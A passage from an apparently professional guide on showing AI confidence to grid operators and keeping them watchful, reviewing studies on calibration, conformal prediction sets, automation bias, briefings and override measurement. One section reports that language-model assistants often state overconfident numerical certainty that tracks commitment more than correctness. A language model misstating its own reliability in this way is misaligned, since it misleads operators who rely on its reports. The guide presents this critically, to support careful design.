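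The closest test of a confidence display with professional operators comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, using a neural network aid that helped them detect and handle in-flight icing. Half the pilots had only a reliability statement, which told them how reliable the aid was overall. The other half had a confidence display, which gave continually updated information about the system's confidence.

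Pilots whose display showed the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't produce the result they wanted. Their trust in the aid was better calibrated, since they estimated its accuracy more precisely.

The reversals probably explain part of the gain. When a pilot has treated the wrong kind of ice and feels the aircraft getting worse, knowing that the aid was unsure of its diagnosis is a good reason to try the other response. An operator at Birch would have similar evidence if the line flow started moving the wrong way after the setpoint change.

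Some caution is needed before copying the result. Each pilot met far more icing in one series of approaches than most would in years of ordinary flying. McGuirl and Sarter compared two kinds of information about an aid, so their experiment doesn't show whether pilots with the confidence display did better than pilots with no aid at all. In the earlier icing experiment, pilots given inaccurate information did worse than pilots given none. How much a display helps will also depend on how accurate its confidence estimates are.

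*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a review from the US Army Research Laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, gives a reason why an overall figure might serve pilots badly. It finds that people's trust at one moment closely predicts their trust at the next, and that people adjust it less and less with experience. Trust can therefore lag well behind a change in how reliable a system is. An operator who has used a tool through a calm month will go into the first storm trusting it as much as before. A confidence figure can fall as soon as the storm arrives, if the model detects the change.

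### Better trust, same decisions

Other experiments have found only the first half of McGuirl and Sarter's result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people online to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and education. Each made 40 predictions, and after each one chose between their own answer and a model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

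People who saw no confidence figure relied on the model about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw one switched to the model significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even when they had to let the model decide without seeing its answer.

Seeing the model's confidence did not make participants' final answers more accurate. The model got 75% right and the participants alone got 65%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the model was sure, the case was usually easy and the two already agreed. When it was unsure, the participants were struggling too, so they had no better answer of their own when they distrusted the model. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants one attribute, marital status, that the model they worked with lacked, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because the advantage was too small.

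A low confidence figure helps when the operator has information the model lacks, such as a phone call saying that a factory is closing early. If the operator and the model both rely on the same demand forecast and the same faulty meter, the figure warns the operator but leaves them with no better information to act on. The money for a confidence display is then better spent on another source of evidence, such as a second meter.

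Zhang and colleagues also tried showing people which attributes had led the model to its answer. In this test, which had only nine participants, the explanations did not change when people trusted the model or improve their accuracy.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied only the confidence an AI displayed. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo came from, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

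| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of its advice. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Both groups trusted the AI about as much as people whose AI was calibrated.

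In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice photo and a summary of the AI's performance at the end. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. But they lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages and rejected more good advice, so the outcome didn't significantly improve. The AI was still right 70% of the time, and people would have done better to keep using it while mentally correcting its percentages, but that is difficult. If a site finds that its tool shows 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, it should correct the figure before operators see it rather than rely on a notice that the tool is overconfident.

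Guessing cities in a short online session is very different from running a grid, and operators who see outcomes for months might eventually notice a ten-point error. That could take a long time, though, if they see a few dozen suggestions a month.

### Should the display exaggerate?

A correct percentage can still mislead if people don't take it at face value. Prospect theory, a widely used account of how people make risky choices, includes a formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p:

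w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, a value fitted to people in the United States. Under the formula, people with this value weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 80% as if it were about 68%. They proposed applying the formula in reverse, so that a model that is right 79% of the time would display about 90%.

Two experiments tested the idea on US online workers. In the first, 150 people each saw 20 rain predictions, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor event, and then learned whether it had rained. The second used loan applications. Correcting the model's calibration alone did not make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely. Adding the prospect theory adjustment raised the correlation between predictions and decisions significantly above that of every other version. People's stated trust was the same for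 all versions.

Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), whom Nizri and colleagues cite, similarly found that people made more accurate final decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was. Li and colleagues found the reverse. Exaggerating a model's confidence may help people who put too little weight on good advice and harm those who already put enough weight on it, but neither experiment settles this.

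A control room should not adopt the adjustment. An operator with a written rule to follow suggestions above 80% would see 90%, follow the suggestion, and do slightly worse on average, because the true chance was 79%. Engineers and investigators reading the log would find that the screen overstated the model's accuracy by design. A simpler remedy is to show the threshold next to the figure, as in "84%, worth following above 80%". The operator can then compare two numbers without having to judge how high 84% is.

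### Numbers, words and colours

People also disagree about what the figure measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about displays showing "high confidence" or "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings within an hour.

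An operator who sees only "Confidence: 84%" has to decide what it means, and two operators on the same shift may decide differently. A control room can avoid much of this confusion by naming the event the percentage refers to, as in "Chance that the line will be below 400 megawatts at 17:30 if you do this: 84%".

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a graphic, some form of source information, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display. The experiment measured opinions of a single answer, so it provides little evidence about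 whether the indicators would have improved people's actions. But the results suggest that learning whether an answer was correct quickly outweighs the choice of format.

Words such as "likely" and "very confident" save space, but people differ widely in what they take them to mean. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedging made people warier of right and wrong answers alike, lowering their confidence and their acceptance of advice without making them more accurate. A figure such as "80%" is also easier to pass on accurately by telephone than "fairly sure".

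A percentage can look more precise than the evidence allows, though. A record of 200 suggestions is too small to distinguish 83% from 86%, so a display should round to the nearest five or ten percent. Stating the figure as "8 times out of 10", as Zhang and colleagues did, has the same effect.

Colour is the least reliable of the three. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed pilots a prototype that coloured airports' values green where they met the pilot's criteria. One pilot thought the green could lead to too much trust, while another said that a lot of green would give him a good feeling about his choice. Both may be describing the same effect. This evidence is anecdotal, since there were only three pilots, but colour has another problem in control rooms, where green and red already have meanings on screen.

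### Assistants built on language models

A language model that answers questions about alarm records or procedures can state its confidence in a sentence. The model generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure in "I am 90% sure" doesn't come from counting how often its answers were right.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been certain and others where it should not. In the uncertain situations, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to rate its certainty on a numerical scale. On that scale, it tended to give the top rating in every situation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that the confidence language models state follows their commitment to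 an answer more than whether the answer is right.

Words are therefore better than numbers when a language model is rating its own confidence. A control room should not display the model's numbers unless someone has compared its stated accuracy with its observed accuracy in the same kind of table, using questions from that site. For an assistant that answers questions about alarm records, a link to the log entries behind each answer lets the operator check it more quickly and reliably.

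### A list of possible answers

When a model's output doesn't clearly point to one answer, the display can show several. Suppose a learned model diagnoses faults in a chemical plant and gives each possible cause a score. A method called conformal prediction turns these scores into a list that contains the true cause a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

Engineers take 99 past faults with known causes that the model didn't train on. For each fault, they look up the model's score for the true cause, and then they sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest. If the tenth lowest is 0.15, the display lists every cause that scores 0.15 or more for a new fault. When the new fault comes from the same conditions as the 99, the score of its true cause is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the display leaves that cause off only if its score falls in the lowest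 ten places. The list therefore contains the true cause at least 90% of the time.

The model might score a worn pump at 0.55, a blocked filter at 0.25, a faulty sensor at 0.12 and a leak at 0.08. The display would then list the pump and the filter. In a clearer case the pump might score 0.93 and appear alone, so the operator can judge from the length of the list how hard the case is. The 90% coverage holds even if the model's scores are badly overconfident, because the method uses only their ranking among past cases.

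*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists on 450 people in three tasks, including naming objects in photos. People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. They were also fastest with the conformal lists on two of the tasks, but on the third, people with no list were fastest because a list takes time to read.

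The method's 90% is an average over all faults, so the list can meet that target and still miss often when the fault is rare. The list also doesn't show which entry is more likely, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, so an operator can't check an entry against a threshold such as 80%. A pilot who reads "wing or tail" knows that the diagnosis is uncertain but still has to choose between opposite responses.

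A list of possible causes works best when one first step is safe whichever cause is the real one. For example, if switching to a standby pump with its own filter deals with both a worn pump and a blocked filter, the operator can switch now and find out later which it was. When no single step is safe for every cause, the display should also show the probability of each cause, once those probabilities have been checked for calibration, or name the reading that would tell the causes apart.

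### When conditions are unfamiliar

Every check so far assumes that the current case resembles past ones, but a model's confidence can rise as that assumption fails. Suppose a model uses t, the number of degrees by which a transformer's oil is hotter than normal, to estimate the chance that the cooling fan has failed. In the training data, t ran from 0 to 20, and the fitted formula is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 0.2 × (t − 10). The model gives 88% at 20 degrees above normal and 99% at 35 degrees. But no fan failure in the records produced 35 degrees. The operator, seeing 99%, sends someone to look at the fan, when the cause may be a fault inside the transformer, which the training data did not include.

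The formula continues the trend it learned and contains no record of where the training data ended, so a separate check has to provide any out-of-range warning.

Checking each input against its past range would catch the 35 degrees, but on a large system it would also raise constant false warnings. If a model has 500 inputs and the check flags the most extreme 2% of each one's past values, about ten inputs will be flagged at any ordinary moment. The check would also miss the two lines out of service near Birch, since each has been out before.

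A program can catch unusual combinations by measuring how far the present state is from the nearest cases in the training data, or by using an autoencoder, as some learned alarms do. A third method is to train several models on different samples of the data and warn when their outputs differ. The outputs tend to be similar where the data were plentiful and to differ elsewhere, although the models can all be wrong at once.

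Engineers can test a warning before relying on it by leaving the coldest winter out of the training data and running the model on that winter. The warning should come on, and the model should do worse while it is on. If the suggestions work just as often with the warning as without it, the warning doesn't identify the less reliable ones, and operators will learn to ignore it.

NERC's white paper on AI advises that systems warn users and defer to them. Deferring could mean withdrawing the suggestion, or leaving it on the screen for the operator to use or ignore. In either case, the display should remove the confidence figure, because the warning is a reason to doubt it. The guarantee behind a conformal list no longer holds either.

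An operator who loses the suggestion needs something else to work with, so the warning should include what is unfamiliar and which tools still work. For example, it could read, "Both lines near Birch are out, which never happens in the training data. Contingency analysis is unaffected."

### Pilots who refused to judge the aid in an emergency

All these displays are designed on the assumption that the operator will consider how far to trust the tool. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues extended the interviews that produced the comments on green colouring. They spoke to eight pilots in all, who averaged over 10,000 flying hours, about two prototype aids for diverting to another airport. In the test scenario, a passenger had a heart attack. One prototype ranked the airports, and the other showed problems with each, such as a storm on the route.

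The researchers asked what the pilots would do if the system lacked important information, such as the location of a no-fly zone. Seven of the eight said they would use the system only if they could rely on it. They did not want to wonder whether it was correct while making the decision. One said that doing so "occupies me more than making the decision myself."

Yet the same pilots did not intend to trust the aid blindly. Six would double-check it, and five would make up their own minds before consulting it. The researchers explain that the pilots wanted a tool they could fit into their own way of deciding, and didn't want questioning it to become their main task. The pilots asked to see how recent the information was and where it came from, but none asked how the system worked inside.

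The interviewed pilots gave opinions on prototypes they had watched but couldn't use, and all the airline pilots among them flew for German carriers. In McGuirl and Sarter's simulator, pilots under pressure did make good use of confidence information. The two findings may be compatible, because the simulator pilots had a continuously updated display and 28 approaches in which to get used to it. The interviewed pilots were rejecting a judgement they would have to make from scratch during an emergency. One of them had made only four or five diversions in 12 years.

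### Slow decisions and fast ones

An operator choosing tonight's reserve at two in the afternoon has time to weigh a percentage. The screen can show the chance, the threshold and the alternatives, with the table of past accuracy one click away. The operator also has time to look for information the model lacks, which the income experiment suggests is needed for better trust to lead to better decisions.

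When a severe overload leaves only a few minutes to act, engineers and operators should already have decided how sure the model must be for its suggestion to appear. They can agree on a threshold for each kind of emergency, and the software can apply it. The operator sees the suggestion if the model's confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, the screen shows the diagnosis and "No suggestion: model unsure", so that nobody mistakes the missing suggestion for an all-clear. This is close to what the pilots asked for, since every suggestion shown has already passed a test.

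The threshold for emergencies needs care because it can be much lower than the everyday one. In the invented figures above, it fell from 80% to 20% when the consequences of doing nothing became more serious. A site that always withholds suggestions below 80% would hide some that were better than doing nothing. Operators should also be able to call up a withheld suggestion, because they may know something that makes a 60% chance worth taking.

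A warning can also appear only when an operator seems to trust the tool too much or too little. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, summarise an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020) in which each of four cues improved trust calibration compared with no cue. The slides recommend showing cues only when trust is clearly off, but the reported result doesn't compare occasional cues with a permanent display. In a control room, the software might detect that an operator has accepted six suggestions in a row that were below the agreed threshold. It can then send a message to that operator alone, and delay it until the overload is over.

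Confidence figures also end up in the event log. One of the pilots told Storath and colleagues that a screenshot from a certified tool would help defend a decision in court. After an accident, an operator who followed a suggestion marked 95% is likewise in a safer position than one who overrode it, even if the override was sensible. Managers who put percentages on the screen should tell operators in advance, in writing, that they may decline a high-confidence suggestion if they state a reason. Otherwise operators will feel pressure to follow the tool to protect themselves, whether or not it is right.

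## Preparing operators and keeping them watchful

A learned tool that makes one mistake in 200 suggestions is good but hard to supervise. An operator who gets ten suggestions a shift and spends half a minute checking each one will find a mistake about every 20 shifts, after 100 minutes of checking. The checks are worthwhile because one bad setpoint can do far more harm than the loss of 100 minutes of work. But on most shifts they find nothing, and operators always have other work to do.

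### Watching something that nearly always works

Researchers call people complacent when they check an automatic system too little to notice its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant at a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

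In experiments, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were poor, so consistent performance can apparently make people less watchful even when it isn't good. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whatever the reliability, which suggests that the lapses came from competing work rather than boredom. An operator may therefore monitor a learned tool well on a quiet night but neglect it during a disturbance, when conditions are most likely to differ from the training data.

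*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka's team, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of the students, an aid announced the events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The team had told the students with the aid that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

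Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to about 89. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, students who had it got about 11 more right. On the other 12, they got about six fewer right. If mistakes of the kind the aid caused were about twice as serious as ordinary ones, the students would have been better off without it.

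The students with the aid missed events even though they underestimated it, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Too much trust therefore doesn't explain these results, and a source label that makes operators slightly more suspicious may not make them check more. The students who thought the aid made the most mistakes were less likely to follow its wrong instructions, but following them correlated more strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid let them offload responsibility.

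Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it had no effect. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a permanent label on automatic output. Adding a second person made no difference either, even though both members of a pair had the job of watching.

The students' training did affect how many of the aid's six wrong instructions they followed. Those told that they could check the instructions followed 3.84 on average. Those told that they must check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. The last group was also told about both forms of automation bias (missing events and following wrong instructions) and followed 2.59.

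Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, and no remedy reduced that number. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people a moment to remember their training, and they get no such moment when the aid is silent.

Parasuraman and Manzey reached a bleaker conclusion in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and wrote that simple practice can't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that teams are prone to it too. The result from Skitka's last group is consistent with this, because its members showed less automation bias but still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average.

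### Telling operators how often it is right

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid was, using 24 participants in a simulated combat task. The aid recognised friendly soldiers by a signal from their equipment and answered "unknown" for everyone else, including friends whose equipment had failed. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was. Those participants were better at adjusting how readily they treated a target as hostile.

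A stated reliability figure can also mislead operators. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, describe a laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some people matched how often they agreed with an aid to its stated reliability. If they had read that it was right 80% of the time, they agreed with it about 80% of the time. With two possible answers, someone who picks at random which fifth of the advice to reject will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for someone who always agrees.

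Accuracy figures split by situation help operators reject the right suggestions, and they are as easy to print as a single overall figure. For instance, a site's records might show that a tool was wrong in 40 of its last 200 suggestions, and that 31 of those mistakes were among the 50 suggestions it made while a line was out of service. The tool would have been right 80% of the time overall, but 38% of the time with a line out and 94% of the time otherwise.

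### Telling operators when it fails, and why

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used the flight task from the 1993 experiments but told participants that the automatic routine was more reliable in some circumstances than in others. With this information, people caught more of the routine's failures and did no worse at their other tasks.

Woroch and colleagues tested a similar briefing for the FAA. Sixteen FAA staff with no experience of managing traffic flow rerouted simulated flights around storms. They had four minutes for each group of five flights, while also doing two side tasks that were sometimes light and sometimes heavy. In most scenarios, a tool recommended one route or three. In half of these scenarios, its recommendations usually included the best route, and in the other half they never did.

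Eight of the participants got three extra slides and a reference card. They learned that the tool used one of two algorithms, one developed with dispatchers of eastbound flights and the other with dispatchers of westbound flights. They also learned that each algorithm did well only in its own direction. The researchers showed everyone the algorithm and the flight direction before each scenario, but only the briefed group knew that the match between them mattered.

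The briefed group chose better routes when the side tasks were heavy. When the side tasks were light, both groups did equally well, presumably because everyone had time to compare routes themselves. The briefed participants also reported relying on the tool much more when it was reliable than when it wasn't, while the others reported about the same reliance throughout. So with light side tasks, the briefing changed people's reported reliance on the tool but not how well they chose routes.

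The briefing can have added only a few percent to scores, because the averages in every condition lay between about 3,950 and 4,300 points. The briefed group also rated the physical effort of the work at 2.8 out of 10, compared with 5.6 in the other group, although both did the same typing and clicking. The extra slides are unlikely to have caused that difference, so the two groups of eight may have differed in other ways, even though they scored alike without the tool.

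Explaining why a tool makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who were told that the aid looked for human-like shapes, which other things can also have, trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

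That explanation made the errors seem reasonable without helping anyone predict the next one. The FAA participants could tell from their card, before each scenario began, whether to expect good advice. An engineer writing a briefing can check whether each sentence would help an operator tell if the tool is likely to do badly that night. "Usually too low when it is colder than −5 °C" would help, but "Forecasts can be wrong because weather is uncertain" would not.

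### Letting operators meet a failure

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared warning people that an automated aid can fail with also letting them experience its failures. Twenty-four people ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin, with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them were told that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. They still didn't check everything, and some people in the experiment followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one. This is the best evidence for practising with failures, though it comes from a small laboratory experiment.

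Operators should practise with some failures in which more than one aid is wrong. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control that combined a simple aid, which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, with a more advanced one. Participants were worse at noticing the advanced aid's failure when the highlighting failed as well, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. At Birch, one faulty meter could make both the diagnosis and the suggested remedy wrong, and an operator who has practised only with bad remedies may assume the diagnosis is right.

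General training in the critical use of AI seems to offer less protection. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output, diagnosed six written cases. All of them could consult advice from a language model, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't protect the physicians fully.

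A site can get realistic practice cases from its own log by having engineers pick out occasions when the tool was wrong and replay them in the training simulator. Operators should meet these cases without warning, mixed with many good suggestions, because people who know that a failure is coming will look for it. (Putting known errors into live work is mainly a way to measure checking, and it carries risks of its own.)

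Practice with obvious failures won't prepare operators for a gradual decline. If a retrained tool falls from 98% right to 94%, an operator who gets ten suggestions a shift will see, on average, three mistakes every five shifts, up from one. But in about one in five of those five-shift periods, the operator will see no more than one mistake, and nothing will seem to have changed. An operator who works alternate weeks and never hears how some suggestions turned out could take months to notice. Engineers who compare each version's results with the last can find the drop much sooner, so they should tell operators about it.

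### From checking to clicking

NERC's white paper on AI in grid operations describes how operators check a new tool's suggestions carefully at first, but pressing "accept" becomes a habit as the suggestions keep turning out well. The log doesn't show this change, because it records the same button press whether an operator studied a suggestion for two minutes or barely read it.

NERC warns that demanding constant scrutiny from operators can backfire. One reason is the time it takes. If a tool makes 60 suggestions in a 12-hour shift and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes two hours away from other work. A compulsory box marked "I have verified this" doesn't create that time, so operators will learn to tick it as automatically as they press "accept". The site then has a record of checks that never happened, which makes the operator look at fault after an accident.

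Asking operators for fewer checks, and expecting them to do every one, is more realistic. Suppose that 12 of the 60 suggestions come while an out-of-range warning is active, and that one in ten of those is wrong, compared with one in 200 of the rest. Checking only the 12 would take 24 minutes and cover 83% of the expected mistakes. The site should test the warning before it relaxes the rule for the other 48. Operators should also check any suggestion that could do serious damage if wrong, however reliable the tool is.

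Doing the tool's job by hand from time to time also helps. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight task and, partway through, had some participants take over the automated monitoring for ten minutes. Once the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. On one or two quiet shifts a month, a control room could have the operator draw up the reserve plan before opening the tool's version.

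Each tool that needs checking takes the operator's attention away from the others. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*. The operators thought that a more volatile power system needs more active balancing and saw automation as essential for it, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems made them hesitant about new ones.

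Fifteen questionnaires are too few to show how common these views are, even in the Nordic countries, but the complaint about tool overload is a useful warning for anyone adding a learned tool along with a course, a label and a checking rule. Operators who already consult six displays to plan the evening will have little attention left for a seventh. Retiring an old tool when a new one arrives may do more to keep them watchful than any training on the new one.

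### A briefing for one tool

The evidence favours briefings that let operators predict failures and know how to respond. The briefing below, which fits on one side of a card, is for an invented demand forecast called Demand 4.2. Its evening figure feeds the reserve program from the earlier example, which proposes 300 megawatts of reserve when the forecast is below 4,300 megawatts and 450 when it is above.

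| Heading | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| What it does | Forecasts demand for the next 48 hours from past demand, the calendar and the weather forecast. Software fitted it to past data. The reserve program uses its 18:00 figure. |
| Where it fails | It learned from ten winters, none colder than −5 °C. Below that, typical errors rise from 60 MW to 150 MW, and it is usually too low. Hold 450 MW of reserve whatever it shows. It has no information about factory closures, so adjust for those by hand. |
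| Recent record | Tested on 200 past evenings: 181 inside the band, 10 above, 9 below. In use since 3 November, 24 evenings: 21 inside, 2 above, 1 below. |
| What changed | Version 4.1 ran about 80 MW high on foggy mornings. Version 4.2 does not. If you have been taking 80 MW off, stop. |
| If you lose it | The chart switches to last week's curve and the tag changes to "last week". Add 30 MW for every degree colder than last week. Hold 450 MW of reserve until the forecast returns. |

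The card has one short sentence stating that the forecast comes from a learned model, and most of the rest covers what the operator should do differently because of that. The record separates test results from live ones. The card leaves out how confident the model is in its current forecast, because that changes from case to case and belongs on the screen.

Operators may read the card without understanding it, so a supervisor can test them in a five-minute talk at the start of a shift. The supervisor might ask, "It's −9 tonight and the forecast is 4,250. How much reserve do you hold?" An operator who understands the card will answer 450 megawatts, even though the program recommends 300. If several operators get this wrong, the card probably needs rewriting. One named person, such as the head of forecasting, should sign each new edition and withdraw the old one on the day the version changes.

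Operators need practice more than explanation to prepare for working without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, and differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that operators who forecast well before the tool arrived will do so when it fails.

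The shifts on which operators plan the reserve by hand can also give them this practice, if they hide the forecast and work from last week's curve. They will then find out whether 30 megawatts per degree is still about right.

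## Measuring whether operators follow and override at the right times

A manager can read the override rate from the event log. Finding out whether the overrides were sensible takes much more work, because somebody has to judge each suggestion.

Suppose a tool makes 200 suggestions, of which 180 are right, and two teams each review all 200 and override 20. Team A rejects 20 right suggestions and accepts all 20 wrong ones, while Team B rejects 15 wrong suggestions and five right ones.

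| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions (180) | Team A 160, Team B 175 | Team A 20, Team B 5 |
| Wrong suggestions (20) | Team A 20, Team B 5 | Team A 0, Team B 15 |

### What the four counts give

The next table adds an imaginary operator who accepts everything without looking.

| Measure | Team A | Team B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
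| Right suggestions followed | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong suggestions caught | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Overrides that were justified | 0% | 75% | No overrides |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 95% | 90% |

Team A would have made more correct decisions by accepting every recommendation. It would also have done slightly better by choosing its 20 overrides at random, which would have caught two wrong recommendations and made 82% of its decisions correct, on average.

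The share of correct decisions treats rejecting a right suggestion and following a wrong one as equally bad. If following a right suggestion saves $1,000 and following a wrong one costs $3,000, as in the earlier example of commands, Team A saves $100,000, Team B saves $160,000, and the operator who accepts everything saves $120,000.

The share of overrides that were justified is the easiest measure to collect, because a reviewer has to check only 20 cases instead of 200. But it leaves out every wrong suggestion that the team accepted. A team that correctly overrode one wrong suggestion and accepted 19 others that were also wrong would score 100%.

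Sorting suggestions into right and wrong, as the table does, is difficult. Wenskovitch and colleagues called it a major challenge in their trial of a grid tool, because operators can prevent the same violation in more than one way. A site could count a suggestion as right if it stays within every limit and costs at most, say, 10% more than the cheapest plan that does. Engineers should choose that definition before they see what the operators did.

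An operator who accepts a suggestion may have planned to do the same thing anyway, so acceptance alone doesn't show reliance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, therefore give separate measures for cases in which a person follows the tool but would have decided differently without it. A control room can identify some of these cases by having operators write down their own plan before seeing the recommendation on a sample of occasions.

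### Two decades of drug alerts

Hospitals have the largest record of overrides. When a physician orders a drug, software checks the order and may warn about an allergy, the dose or another drug the patient takes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that physicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

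A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. In one intensive care study, physicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 89% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of alerts about patients with weak kidneys, physicians overrode 78%, but reviewers judged only 29% of those overrides appropriate. If the reviewed cases were typical, physicians wrongly overrode about 10% of all alerts in the first study and 55% in the second.

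Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, went further and counted both appropriate and inappropriate responses, whether physicians followed or overrode the alert. They compared 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul with the patients' records. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and physicians overrode 15 of those. Physicians also rightly overrode 340 irrelevant alerts and wrongly followed eight. The reviewers couldn't decide about the other six. So although 96% of the overrides were justified, physicians overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

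Park and colleagues picked 200 alerts that the hospital's log showed as overridden and 182 that it showed as accepted. They counted 355 overrides in total, so physicians had actually overridden at least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts. In those cases, the physicians dropped the order when the alert appeared, then entered the same order again within 48 hours.

An earlier study of the same hospital, based only on the log, found an override rate of 62%, compared with 93% in the reviewed sample. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the sample covered 20 kinds of alert that physicians often override, and the hospital had changed the supplier of its alert rules.

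A control room's log can misclassify how operators respond to recommendations. An operator who accepts 250 megawatts for the gas unit at Birch and moves it back to 210 ten minutes later has overridden the recommendation, even if the log shows it as accepted. A log can also count a recommendation as overridden when it worked. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that physicians overrode 88% of alerts about very severe interactions, but an overridden alert could still prompt them to stop one of the drugs later or order a heart tracing.

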